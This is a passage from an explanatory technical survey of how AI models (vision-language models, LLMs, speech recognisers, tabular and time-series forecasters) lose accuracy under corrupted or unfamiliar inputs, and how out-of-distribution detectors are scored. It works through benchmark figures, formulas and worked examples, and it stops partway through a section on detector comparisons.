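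The questions came from two collections. Those in MMBench are mostly about things visible in the picture, while those in MMMU-Pro are harder, cover academic subjects and have ten possible answers. On MMBench, cutting the brightness to a tenth, the high setting, lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average across nine models. Glass blur at its low setting reduced it by 8.1 points, although the picture still looks fairly clear to a person. The worst distortion, a sixfold enlargement that fills in the new pixels by interpolation, lowered accuracy by up to 34 points.

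The brightness figure is doubtful. Elsewhere the paper gives a drop of 4.0 points for the three Qwen models, which is more than the share of their answers it reports as changing from right to wrong. On either figure, though, darkness lowered those models' accuracy less than mild glass blur, which lowered it by 7.0 points.

Darkening a picture leaves every outline in place, while glass blur moves neighbouring pixels around. Saxena and colleagues think this difference matters because most of these models cut a picture into small patches before processing it, and disturbances inside a patch may produce patterns unlike any in training. Strong JPEG compression, which largely preserves the layout, lowered the Qwen models' scores by only 0.3 points. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing these models with ones that don't use patches.

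Glass blur became less harmful as its severity rose. For the Qwen models, the accuracy loss shrank from 7.0 points at the low setting to 5.6 at the middle one and 4.1 at the high one. This may be because the published settings increase only the amount of smoothing, which could hide the displaced pixels. If so, "high" is the wrong label for that setting, since it harms a model least. The labels may not be comparable between distortions either, because "low" blur and "low" noise are not necessarily equally mild.

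Within a single distortion, severity still predicted difficulty fairly well on MMBench. The average rank correlation between severity and the loss of accuracy was 0.71, where 1 means that the loss always grew with severity. On MMMU-Pro it was only 0.34. A stronger setting reduced accuracy less than a weaker one in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. If severity had no effect and no two losses were equal, the three settings would be out of order by chance five times in six.

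Some of the on-or-off changes aren't corruptions in the usual sense, because they can alter the right answer. Mirroring a picture swaps left and right, and inverting its colours turns a white kettle black. Turning the picture upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points and inverting its colours lowered them by 10.1, but a model that described the altered picture correctly would also lose points on questions about position or colour.

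### How much of the picture's benefit is left

A model can sometimes answer a question without looking at the picture, for instance by ruling out silly options. A distortion can't take away that part of its score. Saxena and colleagues therefore measured each model's accuracy with the picture removed and defined visual gain as

visual gain = accuracy with clean pictures − accuracy with no picture

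They then divided the loss from a distortion by this gain:

relative corruption error = (accuracy with clean pictures − accuracy with distorted pictures) / visual gain × 100%

A value of 100% means that the distorted picture is no more use than no picture at all. (Despite the similar name, this is different from ImageNet-C's relative score, which compares a model's losses with AlexNet's.)

Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, answered 88.4% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean pictures and 40.2% without pictures, a visual gain of 48.2 points. The sixfold enlargement lowered its accuracy by 26.3 points, to 62.1%. Its relative corruption error was therefore 26.3 / 48.2, or about 55%, meaning the enlargement removed a little over half the benefit of seeing the pictures.

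On MMMU-Pro, the same model scored 31.5% with pictures and 24.4% without. Because the visual gain is only 7.1 points, a loss of 7.4 points gives a relative corruption error of 104%. Saxena and colleagues call distortions above 100% truly adversarial, but the gain here is about 38 questions out of 532, and the loss exceeds it by only one or two. When the visual gain is this small, a few questions can change the measure a lot. The model's average over all 133 settings was −6.8%, which would mean that distortions slightly improved its accuracy, by half a point.

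### Which drops are larger than chance?

To save computing time, the team used a fifth of each collection, which left 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. Fixed random seeds ensured that every model saw the same distorted pictures, but a different fifth of the questions would have given slightly different drops in accuracy.

The size of this uncertainty depends on how many answers change. If a distortion turns a share h of all answers from right to wrong and a share g from wrong to right, the drop in accuracy is h − g, and its standard error over n questions is

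√[(h + g − (h − g)²) / n]

At low severity on MMBench, h averaged 1.79% and g averaged 1.05%, a drop of 0.74 points with a standard error of 0.57, or a 95% margin of about 1.1 points either way. On MMMU-Pro, the average drop at the same severity was 0.42 points, with a margin of about 1.7. A single model's drop of this size is therefore indistinguishable from no drop. Both margins also exceed the paper's one-point limit for calling a distortion benign, so many settings could fall on either side of that limit by chance.

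The large effects are well outside their margins of error. Qwen3-VL-4B's loss of 7.0 points under mild glass blur has a margin of about 2 points, and its loss of 26.3 points has a margin of about 3 points.

Small samples are a bigger problem for worst-case scores, because the largest of 133 measured drops is partly due to chance. If a model's true accuracy on MMMU-Pro were the same in all 133 settings, with as many changed answers as at low severity, and the settings varied independently, its largest measured drop would still be around 2 points. The two Molmo2 models had worst-case drops of 5.6 points on MMMU-Pro, so a fair part of that figure could be chance. Chance matters little on MMBench, where the same enlargement was the worst setting for every model.

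### Worst-case and average scores

The two ways of summarising a model's losses can rank models differently, as the results for nine models on MMBench show. The last column is the mean over all 133 settings.

| Model | Accuracy on clean pictures (%) | Visual gain (points) | Largest drop (points) | Mean relative corruption error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 48.2 | 26.3 | 3.9 |
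| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 48.2 | 30.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 47.7 | 29.4 | 3.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 44.9 | 30.5 | 7.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 50.8 | 31.7 | 6.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 44.5 | 29.4 | 6.0 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 43.6 | 33.1 | 5.5 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 48.4 | 33.9 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 44.1 | 32.1 | 6.4 |

Molmo2-8B had the largest single drop, 33.9 points, but the third-best average. That drop occurred in only one of 133 settings, so it added just a quarter of a point to the model's average loss, and Molmo2-8B did well in most of the other settings. InternVL3.5-4B had a smaller worst-case drop but the worst average, because it lost a moderate amount of accuracy under many distortions.

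A shop choosing between models needs to weight accuracy in each setting by how often its own pictures look like that, which neither score does. Suppose some of its pictures are enlarged sixfold and the rest are clean. Molmo2-8B scores 88.4% on clean pictures and 54.5% on enlarged ones, while InternVL3.5-14B scores 86.6% and 57.2%. InternVL3.5-14B would make fewer mistakes only if more than 40% of the pictures were enlarged. A shop that can't tolerate a period of low accuracy, or doesn't know what its pictures will look like, has more reason to compare worst-case scores.

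The best fix may be to remove the step that damages the input. For example, if a shop's own software enlarges pictures before passing them to the model, changing that software would preserve more accuracy than switching between any two models in the table.

Reasoning at length before answering didn't protect the model from losing accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% when it answered directly, and its "thinking" version scored 50.0%. Under the sixfold enlargement, they scored 26.3% and 26.9%. The thinking version lost nearly all its advantage because reasoning can't do much with details that the model failed to take in.

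### Right once or right every time

The models in VLM-RobustBench are small by late 2026 standards, and current models make far fewer mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the best models get such questions right every time. It has 544 questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

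These variants differ from corruptions because a new object or layout can change the right answer, and because they aren't ordered by severity. They still test a related kind of fragility, namely whether a model that answers one question correctly is likely to answer a very similar one correctly.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and distinguished pass@4, which requires at least one success in four tries, from pass^4, which requires success on all four. They extended both scores to families of question variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and reached 100% on the family version of pass@4. They averaged 85.8% on the family version of pass^4, which requires consistency across both repeated tries and variants. The best of them, which Faisal identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family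 scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

Part of that gap comes from multiplying probabilities. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, four in a row would all be right 89% of the time, and sixteen 61% of the time. The strict score is still the relevant one for a business that runs a task thousands of times without checking the results.

The scores probably understate how well these models do on easy questions in general. Every original question was one that at least one of five earlier models got wrong at least once in four tries, so the set left out questions that all five could answer reliably. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols, in line with the results for Qwen's thinking models.

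Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found a similar gap in AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Over 24 months of model development, accuracy climbed steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

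## Noisy text, speech, tables and time series

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and it has a separate learned vector for each token. A typing error in one letter can therefore give the model quite different tokens, whereas blurring an image changes thousands of pixels slightly. Models for tables and time series first rescale the numbers in their input, and a single extreme value can distort the rescaling.

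### How a wrong letter changes the tokens

Many tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, use byte-pair encoding. They start from single letters and join neighbouring pieces according to an ordered list of merges, which developers derive from the pairs that occur most often in a large collection of text. Suppose an invented tokenizer has only five merges:

1. l + e → le
2. t + t → tt
3. k + e → ke
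4. tt + le → ttle
5. ke + ttle → kettle

The word "kettle" starts as six letters, and all five merges apply in turn to produce a single token. If a typist swaps the second t and the l, the word becomes "ketlte". It has no l directly before an e and no two t's side by side, so only the third merge applies. The model receives five tokens: ke, t, l, t and e.

None of these pieces is closely related to kettles, so the model must recover the word from their combination and from the rest of the sentence. It often can, because the web text it was trained on contains many misspellings. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges and would usually leave fewer, longer pieces.

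### Imitating a person at a keyboard

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built MulTypo, a generator that imitates human typing errors in 12 languages. It replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, adds a letter, drops one, or swaps two adjacent letters that a trained typist would type with different hands. The chance of picking a word grows with the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely to be picked as a four-letter one. MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, so a maths problem keeps its answer. A typo rate of 10% means one error for every ten words.

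At least 15 people per language judged whether sentences with errors looked natural. In English, they found an average of 10 out of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with fewer than 5 out of 15 sentences with errors generated without regard to keyboard layout. They rated MulTypo sentences as significantly more natural in every language except Arabic.

The team then tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, putting errors in the questions but not the instructions. At a 10% typo rate, the Qwen models' average score on a reading comprehension test fell from just over 50 to about 45. Their average on school mathematics fell from about 40 without errors to about 27 at a 70% rate. Typos had much less effect on judging whether one sentence follows from another, where Qwen's average hardly changed at a 10% rate. A reader can often judge how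 two sentences are related from a few key words, but a maths problem may depend on every clause.

The pattern was the same on harder problems. The team tested three Qwen3 models in five languages on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy generally fell as errors increased, most clearly in Bengali and Russian. With 60 problems per language, a single problem changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

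### Do larger models cope better?

The relative loss in score shrinks with model size in two of the three families Zhao and colleagues tested, although they conclude that size does not guarantee robustness. The table gives this loss at a 10% typo rate, averaged over tasks and languages, with the equivalent in points on the tests' 100-point scales in brackets.

| Family | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
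|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.9% (2.4) | 5.7% (2.9) | 3.7% (2.3) |
| OLMo | 9.5% (1.7) | 7.9% (2.5) | 4.3% (1.7) |
| Qwen | 5.7% (1.7) | 8.2% (4.0) | 5.7% (2.9) |

Typing errors lowered the scores of the largest and smallest Gemma models by almost the same number of points, but the largest model lost a much smaller share of its score because it had a far higher score to begin with. Replacing the small model with the large one would therefore give many more right answers, but the large model would still lose about as many points to typing errors. Additional training to follow instructions also raised scores on clean text without making the models less sensitive to errors.

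The language also mattered, though not consistently. Gemma scored slightly higher in English with errors than without, but lost 11.9% in Russian. Qwen lost 17.5% in Bengali and 5.6% in English. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope best in languages that have plenty of training data and use the Latin alphabet. Qwen lost only 4.7% in Russian, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

### Real typing errors

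The team also compared MulTypo's errors with ones that people had made and later corrected on Wikipedia, using a Gemma model with four billion parameters. At a 10% error rate, the model solved about the same share of maths problems with both, 53.8% and 53.3%. At a 70% rate, it solved 38.8% with MulTypo's errors but only 16.4% with Wikipedia's. Some of that gap may arise because the Wikipedia collection includes cases where one word was replaced by another with a different meaning. Still, the simulated errors, if anything, understated how much real ones reduce accuracy in maths.

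MulTypo also covers only physical keyboards. On a phone, autocorrect may replace a mistyped word with a correctly spelled but wrong one, which changes the meaning without producing unusual tokens.

Japanese typing has a similar complication on any keyboard, because people usually type the sound of a word in Latin letters and software converts it into Japanese script. Typing "sanka" can produce the word for participation, but swapping the last two letters gives "sanak", which the software turns into a meaningless string of characters. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, simulated five kinds of error on 384 multiple-choice questions and tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters. Average accuracy fell from 60.9% to 56.2% with swapped keys and to 54.2% with wrong keys.

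Choosing the wrong word among several that sound alike barely affected accuracy, which was 60.5%. In one question, the software turned "currently" into "original sin", but the rest of the question gave the model enough information to pick the right games console. However, the simulation replaced only words from a prepared list, and only a tenth of those, so many questions may have changed very little. The simulation of wrong keys, by contrast, may have produced stranger text than real slips do, because it replaced a consonant with any other consonant, not just a neighbouring one.

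GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before answering, also lost accuracy with wrong-key typos, falling from 70.8% to 61.5%, a larger drop than the average. All the models in the two typing studies are small compared with the leading models of late 2026, so these figures probably overstate the relative loss in the strongest systems.

### Irrelevant sentences

A correctly spelled sentence can also be noise if the answer doesn't depend on it. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reproduces an example from a 2023 experiment by Shi and colleagues. In the original problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The researchers added a sentence about how old Claire's father was twenty years ago. The answer is still 24, but a model that had solved the original problem failed on the longer one.

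Irrelevant details have also misled models that reason at length. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) shows one conversation in which OpenAI's o3 tries to use numbers from irrelevant sentences, but it doesn't show how common this mistake was. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) sorted several models' failures on altered maths problems by type. Four weaknesses accounted for 80% of the failures, and two of the four involved irrelevant or distracting detail. However, another language model did the sorting, and the problems came from a procedure designed to make models fail.

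One reason for the mistake may be that school problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers. A model trained on many such problems could learn to treat every number as relevant, which works poorly outside textbooks, for example in a customer's email.

Other tests change the problem itself. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists some that swap operator symbols or remove information needed for the answer, which can change the right answer. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) used milder changes, giving Claude Haiku 4.5 a thousand school problems with new names and numbers. The model's accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points when it reasoned in ordinary language.

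Errors can also enter in the middle of a solution. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted mathematical mistakes into chains of reasoning and had models continue from there. Accuracy fell by 58% for Ministral 3B, a small model, and by 7% for GPT 5.2. The larger models were evidently better at noticing or working around a false step, though this doesn't measure how well they handle typos.

### Measuring speech recognition in noise

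The usual measure for speech recognisers is the word error rate. A program lines up the transcript with what the speaker said and counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). With N words spoken,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If someone says "put the kettle on the shelf" and the transcript reads "put a kettle on shelf please", the transcript has one substitution, one deletion and one insertion for six spoken words, so the error rate is 50%. For languages such as Chinese, which don't put spaces between words, researchers usually count characters instead.

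The strength of noise is expressed relative to the speech, as the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) gives the formula that researchers use to set it. For speech with power p_s, they add noise with power

p_n = p_s / 10^(SNR/10)

At 20 dB the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the two have equal power, and at −20 dB the noise has a hundred times the power of the speech.

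Whisper is a family of pre-trained speech recognisers from OpenAI. For *ASR Under Noise* (2025), researchers fine-tuned several versions on clean recordings of Javanese and Sundanese, two languages of Indonesia, and tested them with added noise. These are the results of the smallest version, Whisper-tiny, on one of the languages:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Speech power relative to noise | Word error rate (%) |
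|---|---|---|
| No added noise | – | 60.4 |
| 20 dB | 100 times | 63.2 |
| 10 dB | 10 times | 72.2 |
| 0 dB | equal | 101.5 |
| −10 dB | one tenth | 148.9 |
| −20 dB | one hundredth | 121.8 |

An error rate above 100% means that the recogniser inserted more words than it got right. Every spoken word is either correct (C), substituted (S) or deleted (D), so the number of spoken words is N = C + S + D. The error rate, (S + D + I) / N, therefore exceeds 100% only when the number of inserted words, I, is larger than C.

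The last row is therefore evidence that Whisper-tiny invents text when it can detect almost no speech. If it had produced only empty transcripts, every word would have counted as deleted and its error rate would have been exactly 100%, but at −20 dB its error rate was higher. An invented sentence is also a more serious problem for a reader than a blank, because a blank shows that something is missing.

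### Which recognisers hold up

Room echo affects larger versions of Whisper less. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026) tests this with 1,600 recordings in clean and echoing versions. Echo added 15.5 percentage points to the word error rate of Whisper-tiny and 2.3 to that of Whisper-large-v3. The larger model therefore lost less in both absolute and relative terms, unlike the larger Gemma models with typing errors. Both Whisper models did badly even without echo, with error rates of 54.9% and 29.0%, so the test was hard for other reasons too.

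Even the large version of Whisper had trouble with unfamiliar ways of speaking. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that on one set of Mandarin recordings, Whisper-v3 got 3.95% of characters wrong in normal speech and 18.93% in whispered speech. Whispering removes the vibration of the vocal cords, which normally supplies much of the sound's energy. The recordings had no added noise, but whispered speech is probably rare in the training data.

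Noise can also change which system is best. To classify spoken reviews as positive or negative, a developer can have Whisper transcribe them and pass the text to a language model, or use a single model that accepts sound directly. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compares the two approaches in quiet conditions and with other voices in the background. In quiet conditions, Google's Gemini was right 90.4% of the time, 2 percentage points more often than a pipeline built on Whisper. When the background voices were as loud as the review (0 dB), Gemini fell to 80.2%, while the pipeline lost only 2.6 points and finished 5.6 points ahead. This may be because Whisper, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of varied recordings, removes much of the noise before the language model receives the text.

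The kind of noise matters as well as its power. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) used random noise filtered to match the mix of frequencies in speech, with its loudness varied to follow the rhythm of real sentences. This noise sounds somewhat like distant conversation but contains no words. It makes the test repeatable, but real background talk contains words that a recogniser could transcribe by mistake. People also tend to raise their voices in a noisy room, whereas a simulation usually adds noise to a recording of someone speaking normally.

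### One extreme value in a column of numbers

Suppose a clinic records the ages of five patients as 31, 34, 36, 40 and 44. The mean is 37 and the median, the middle value, is 36. If someone enters the last age as 999, the mean jumps to 228, while the median is still 36.

Many models for numerical data rescale each column before they use it, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread:

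z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

In the clinic's data, the false age raises the standard deviation from 4.6 to about 386, which squeezes all the correct ages together on the new scale. The gap between the patients aged 31 and 40 shrinks from 2 units to 0.02, and a model may struggle to tell them apart by age. *Noise or Signal?* (2025) illustrates the same weakness in methods that rescale time series, and notes that the median remains stable.

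TabPFN, a pre-trained model for tables, rescales columns in this way. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it on about 100 million artificial tables. Given a whole table in which some rows have known answers, TabPFN predicts the missing answers without further training.

Hollmann and colleagues tested the model with outliers by giving each cell of real tables a 2% chance of being altered. They multiplied the chosen cells by a random number between zero and a maximum that they varied. With a maximum of 100, an age of 40 could become anything from 0 to 4,000. At a 2% chance per cell, about 18% of rows would contain at least one altered cell in a table with 10 columns, rising to about 87% with 100 columns.

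Hollmann and colleagues describe TabPFN as very robust to these outliers, and it was no more vulnerable than the methods they compared it with. That is a strong result for a neural network, because those methods included decision trees, which are naturally resistant to outliers. A tree only checks whether a value is above or below a threshold, so if the threshold is 65, an age of 999 has the same effect as an age of 90. An ordinary neural network did much worse in the same test.

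It is less clear why TabPFN copes so well, since rescaling by the mean and standard deviation should make it vulnerable. It was trained on artificial tables with noise, gaps and distorted columns, so it may have learned to discount odd values. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) reports that TabPFN's accuracy also remained high with irrelevant columns and wrong labels, and suggests a similar explanation. However, the paper's tests did not include extreme values. Random errors in single cells are also easier to spot than a month of readings that are 20% too high because of a faulty instrument.

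### Spikes and gaps in time series

A pre-trained forecaster predicts the next values of a quantity, such as electricity use, from its recent history, without training on that particular series. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) describes how one such forecaster, Chronos-2, prepares its input. Chronos-2 rescales each history by that history's mean and standard deviation, then applies the arcsinh function, which leaves small values almost unchanged and compresses large ones. It reverses both steps after forecasting.

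The arcsinh compression helps only in part, because it is applied after rescaling. If 512 readings vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and one of them jumps to 100, the standard deviation rises to about 4.5. Rescaling reduces the spike to 22, and arcsinh then reduces it to 3.8. But rescaling also shrinks the ordinary readings to less than a quarter of their former size, and arcsinh does not restore them.

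Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EIDOS*, inserted random spikes into the histories of a large forecasting benchmark. They scored forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole range of predicted values with the actual one and is lower for better forecasts. At the highest spike level, 0.2, which presumably means that a fifth of the time steps had spikes, the errors of Chronos-2 and another forecaster, Moirai 2, more than doubled, while the error of the team's own model, EIDOS, rose by about 70%. EIDOS learns to predict its own internal description of the future as well as the values themselves, which may make it less sensitive to isolated readings. However, Chronos-2 was more accurate on clean data, so the relative increases make EIDOS look somewhat better than a direct comparison of errors would.

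A single disturbance raises error far less. In *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from MulTypo's), the typical error of three pre-trained forecasters rose by only 2% to 8% after a brief shock such as a spike, even though the researchers placed it where it should matter most. Some of the models were older and the error measure was different, but the increase was probably smaller mainly because a brief shock leaves most of the history intact, unlike spikes in a fifth of the readings.

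*$t_0$* (2026) tested three forecasters after removing between 10% and 75% of the past readings, either at scattered points or in solid blocks like those a sensor outage would leave. Scattered gaps did more harm to all three forecasters at every removal rate, although the researchers had expected the blocks to be worse.

This happens because these models process short runs of readings, called patches, as single units. If a patch holds 16 readings and 10% of all readings are missing at random, the chance that a patch is complete is 0.9^16, or about 19%. If the same number of readings are missing in one block, about 90% of patches are complete. Scattered gaps are easy to fill by drawing a line between neighbouring points, so doing this before forecasting might recover much of the loss.

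### Faulty sensors and real changes

Many sensor faults look little like random spikes. A sensor may freeze at one value, drift slowly or send its readings late. Zhao, Xu and colleagues point out that gaps in the data also tend to cluster around important moments, as when an overloaded power grid stops reporting just as its behaviour changes. Their benchmark simulates such faults. The table compares three pre-trained forecasters with an LSTM, an older kind of network that the researchers trained on each dataset, and with a naive forecast that repeats the last value.

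| Model | Error on clean data | Median rise, brief shock (%) | Median rise, new pattern with gaps (%) | Mean error over all faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.52 | 8 | 87,200 | 162.7 |
| Chronos | 0.61 | 3 | 69,000 | 165.6 |
| Moirai | 0.68 | 2 | 45,800 | 153.1 |
| Naive forecast | 1.24 | 0 | 27,400 | 129.5 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0 | 9 | 0.8 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that pre-trained forecasters are accurate but the most fragile. However, the enormous percentages partly reflect how the forecasts were scored. In the fault with gaps, the researchers changed the recent history to follow a new trend and level, but scored the forecasts against the original future. Any method that relies on the latest readings must then miss by a wide margin, as the naive forecast did even though it has no pre-training. The pre-trained models' mean errors were only 18% to 28% higher than the naive forecast's.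 Much of the remaining difference in the percentages arises because the pre-trained models started from smaller errors.

One likely reason for the LSTM's result is that its internal values have fixed upper and lower limits, so even an extreme input can change its forecast by only a limited amount. A forecaster that scales its output to match its input has no such limit. The LSTM was less accurate than the pre-trained models on clean data, so a user would have to decide how much everyday accuracy to give up for protection against rare faults.

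*Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that pre-trained forecasters adapt to a lasting anomaly within their input window, so their errors jump when it begins and ends but remain low in between. This adaptation is useful if the change is real, as when a factory starts to use twice as much power, but harmful if the meter is broken, because the model will carry the meter's error into its forecasts. The past readings alone may not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

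Rescaling explains why genuine changes in level can be harmless. Suppose every reading in a history x is multiplied by a positive number a and raised by b. The mean and standard deviation change in step, so the rescaled values are the same as before. The network produces the same output, and reversing the scaling gives

f(ax + b) = a·f(x) + b

If traffic on a road rises by 1,000 cars an hour at all times, a forecast from Chronos-2 or TimesFM also rises by 1,000 and its error is unchanged. Bishi and colleagues confirmed this behavior, apart from small rounding errors. Yet the Wasserstein-1 distance, a common measure of shift, would be 1,000 between the old and new readings. For two equally large sets of readings, this distance is the average gap between values of the same rank, so it mostly reflects changes that these models remove.

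The team then looked at real shifts in three collections of traffic data. In the San Diego data, weekends differed least from the reference condition by this measure, with a distance of 55, but Chronos-2's error rose by 29% and TimesFM's by 8%. Quiet hours had a distance of 142 from peak hours, yet both models' errors fell by about a third. On weekends, a simple historical average beat both pre-trained models.

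Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays but only 2% higher on Sundays. This may be because the model's input history covered 128 hours, so on a Saturday it contained almost only weekdays, while on a Sunday it included Saturday. But the length of the history may not be the only cause, because the other two datasets used even shorter histories and had no such problem at weekends. They recorded speed instead of the number of cars, and speed may be easier to predict when roads are clear.

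The improvement in quiet hours also depends on the measure. With fewer cars on the road, a forecast can miss by fewer cars but by a larger percentage. Chronos-2's relative error in San Diego's quiet hours was 63% higher. An operator who needs to know the number of extra cars would call that shift harmless, but one who needs forecasts within 10% of the true flow would not.

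## Whether models recognise unfamiliar inputs and lower their confidence

A classifier's wrong label does less harm if it comes with a warning. Suppose a shop's program can recognise ten products, including kettles, and someone photographs a drill. Every label the program can give is wrong, so the best outcome is for it to flag the picture for an employee. A blurred photograph of a kettle still has a correct label, which the program should give with a confidence that matches how often it is right about such pictures.

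A detector that flags everything unusual will catch new objects but may also reject unusual pictures of known ones. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found this bias in existing detectors, which rated ImageNet-C's corrupted pictures of known objects as more abnormal than ordinary pictures of new objects.

Whether a detector is wrong to reject an altered picture of a kettle depends on how researchers score it. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) counts every altered picture of a known object as normal, so the detector should accept it. Failure detection, like the criterion Baek and colleagues favour, counts the picture as normal only if the classifier labels it correctly. Failure detection suits a shop better, because rejecting a kettle that the classifier would have labelled a toaster prevents an error.

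### Three ways to score an input

The last layer of a classifier gives each of the K classes a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The simplest detector flags an input if the maximum softmax probability, the highest probability the model assigns to any class, falls below a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced this method and warned that the probability is misleading on its own as a measure of confidence. It can still be useful for ranking inputs.

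The energy score uses the overall size of the logits:

E(x) = −log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

Familiar inputs tend to produce large logits and therefore low energy. Suppose a model gives the classes kettle, toaster and lamp logits of 10, 2 and 1 for a photograph of a kettle, and 4, −4 and −5 for a photograph of a drill. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same in both cases, so the model classifies both objects as kettles with 99.95% confidence. But their energies are about −10 and −4, so a threshold between the two would flag the drill as unfamiliar. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real example in which a normal picture and an outlier had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

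Energy has its own bias because some classes have larger logits than others on normal data, even when the evidence for them is no stronger. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit before computing the energy.

Distance scores use the features f(x), the numbers that the network computes just before the logits. A developer calculates the mean features μ_c of each class in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those means. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

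d(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to features that normally vary a lot. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a value 10 units from the mean adds 1 to the squared distance for the first feature and 100 for the second. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that the distance also depends heavily on the length of the feature vector, so outliers with short vectors can pass as normal. Scaling all vectors to the same length improved detection.

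### How to read a detector's results

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen outlier as more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal input. Random guessing gives 50%. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, but a working system must use a single threshold.

The false-positive rate at 95% acceptance, or FPR@95, describes a detector's performance at a single threshold, which a developer sets so that 95% of normal inputs pass. It is the share of outliers that also pass, so lower is better. A "false positive" here is an outlier that the detector missed, not a false alarm.

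Neither measure reflects how rare outliers are. Suppose 10,000 inputs include 100 outliers, and the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs and misses 20% of outliers. It catches 80 outliers but also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 normal inputs. Of its 575 flags, 80 are correct, a precision of about 14%. The table shows the same detector with other shares of outliers.

| Outliers among 10,000 inputs | Outliers caught | False alarms | Precision (%) |
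|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | about 500 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64 |
| 6,000 | 4,800 | 200 | 96 |

The last row is realistic in some fields. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that 60% to 80% of the genetic sequences in a real bacterial sample can come from unknown classes. In most uses, nobody knows the share of unfamiliar inputs in advance, and *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) defines the problem with this share unknown. A shop could estimate the share by checking a random sample of its pictures.

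### Near and far outliers

Researchers call outliers "near" if they resemble the classes a model was trained on and "far" if they don't. For a classifier trained on certain animals, plants and vehicles, a picture of another kind of animal is a near outlier and a picture of a house number is a far one.

Fort and colleagues showed that pre-training could greatly improve the detection of near outliers. They pre-trained a vision transformer (ViT) on the full ImageNet collection rather than the usual 1,000-class subset. They then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and used the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as near outliers. With the Mahalanobis distance, the model reached an AUROC of 96%, compared with a previous best of about 85%. On far outliers, its AUROC was around 98% or higher.

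Pre-training only partly explained the result. A ResNet-50 with similar pre-training reached only 82% on the near outliers. Using labels in pre-training also helped. A transformer pre-trained without labels scored 89%, while one pre-trained with them scored 93%, even when the researchers stopped its fine-tuning early to match the first transformer's accuracy.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods and found that none was best on every dataset. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

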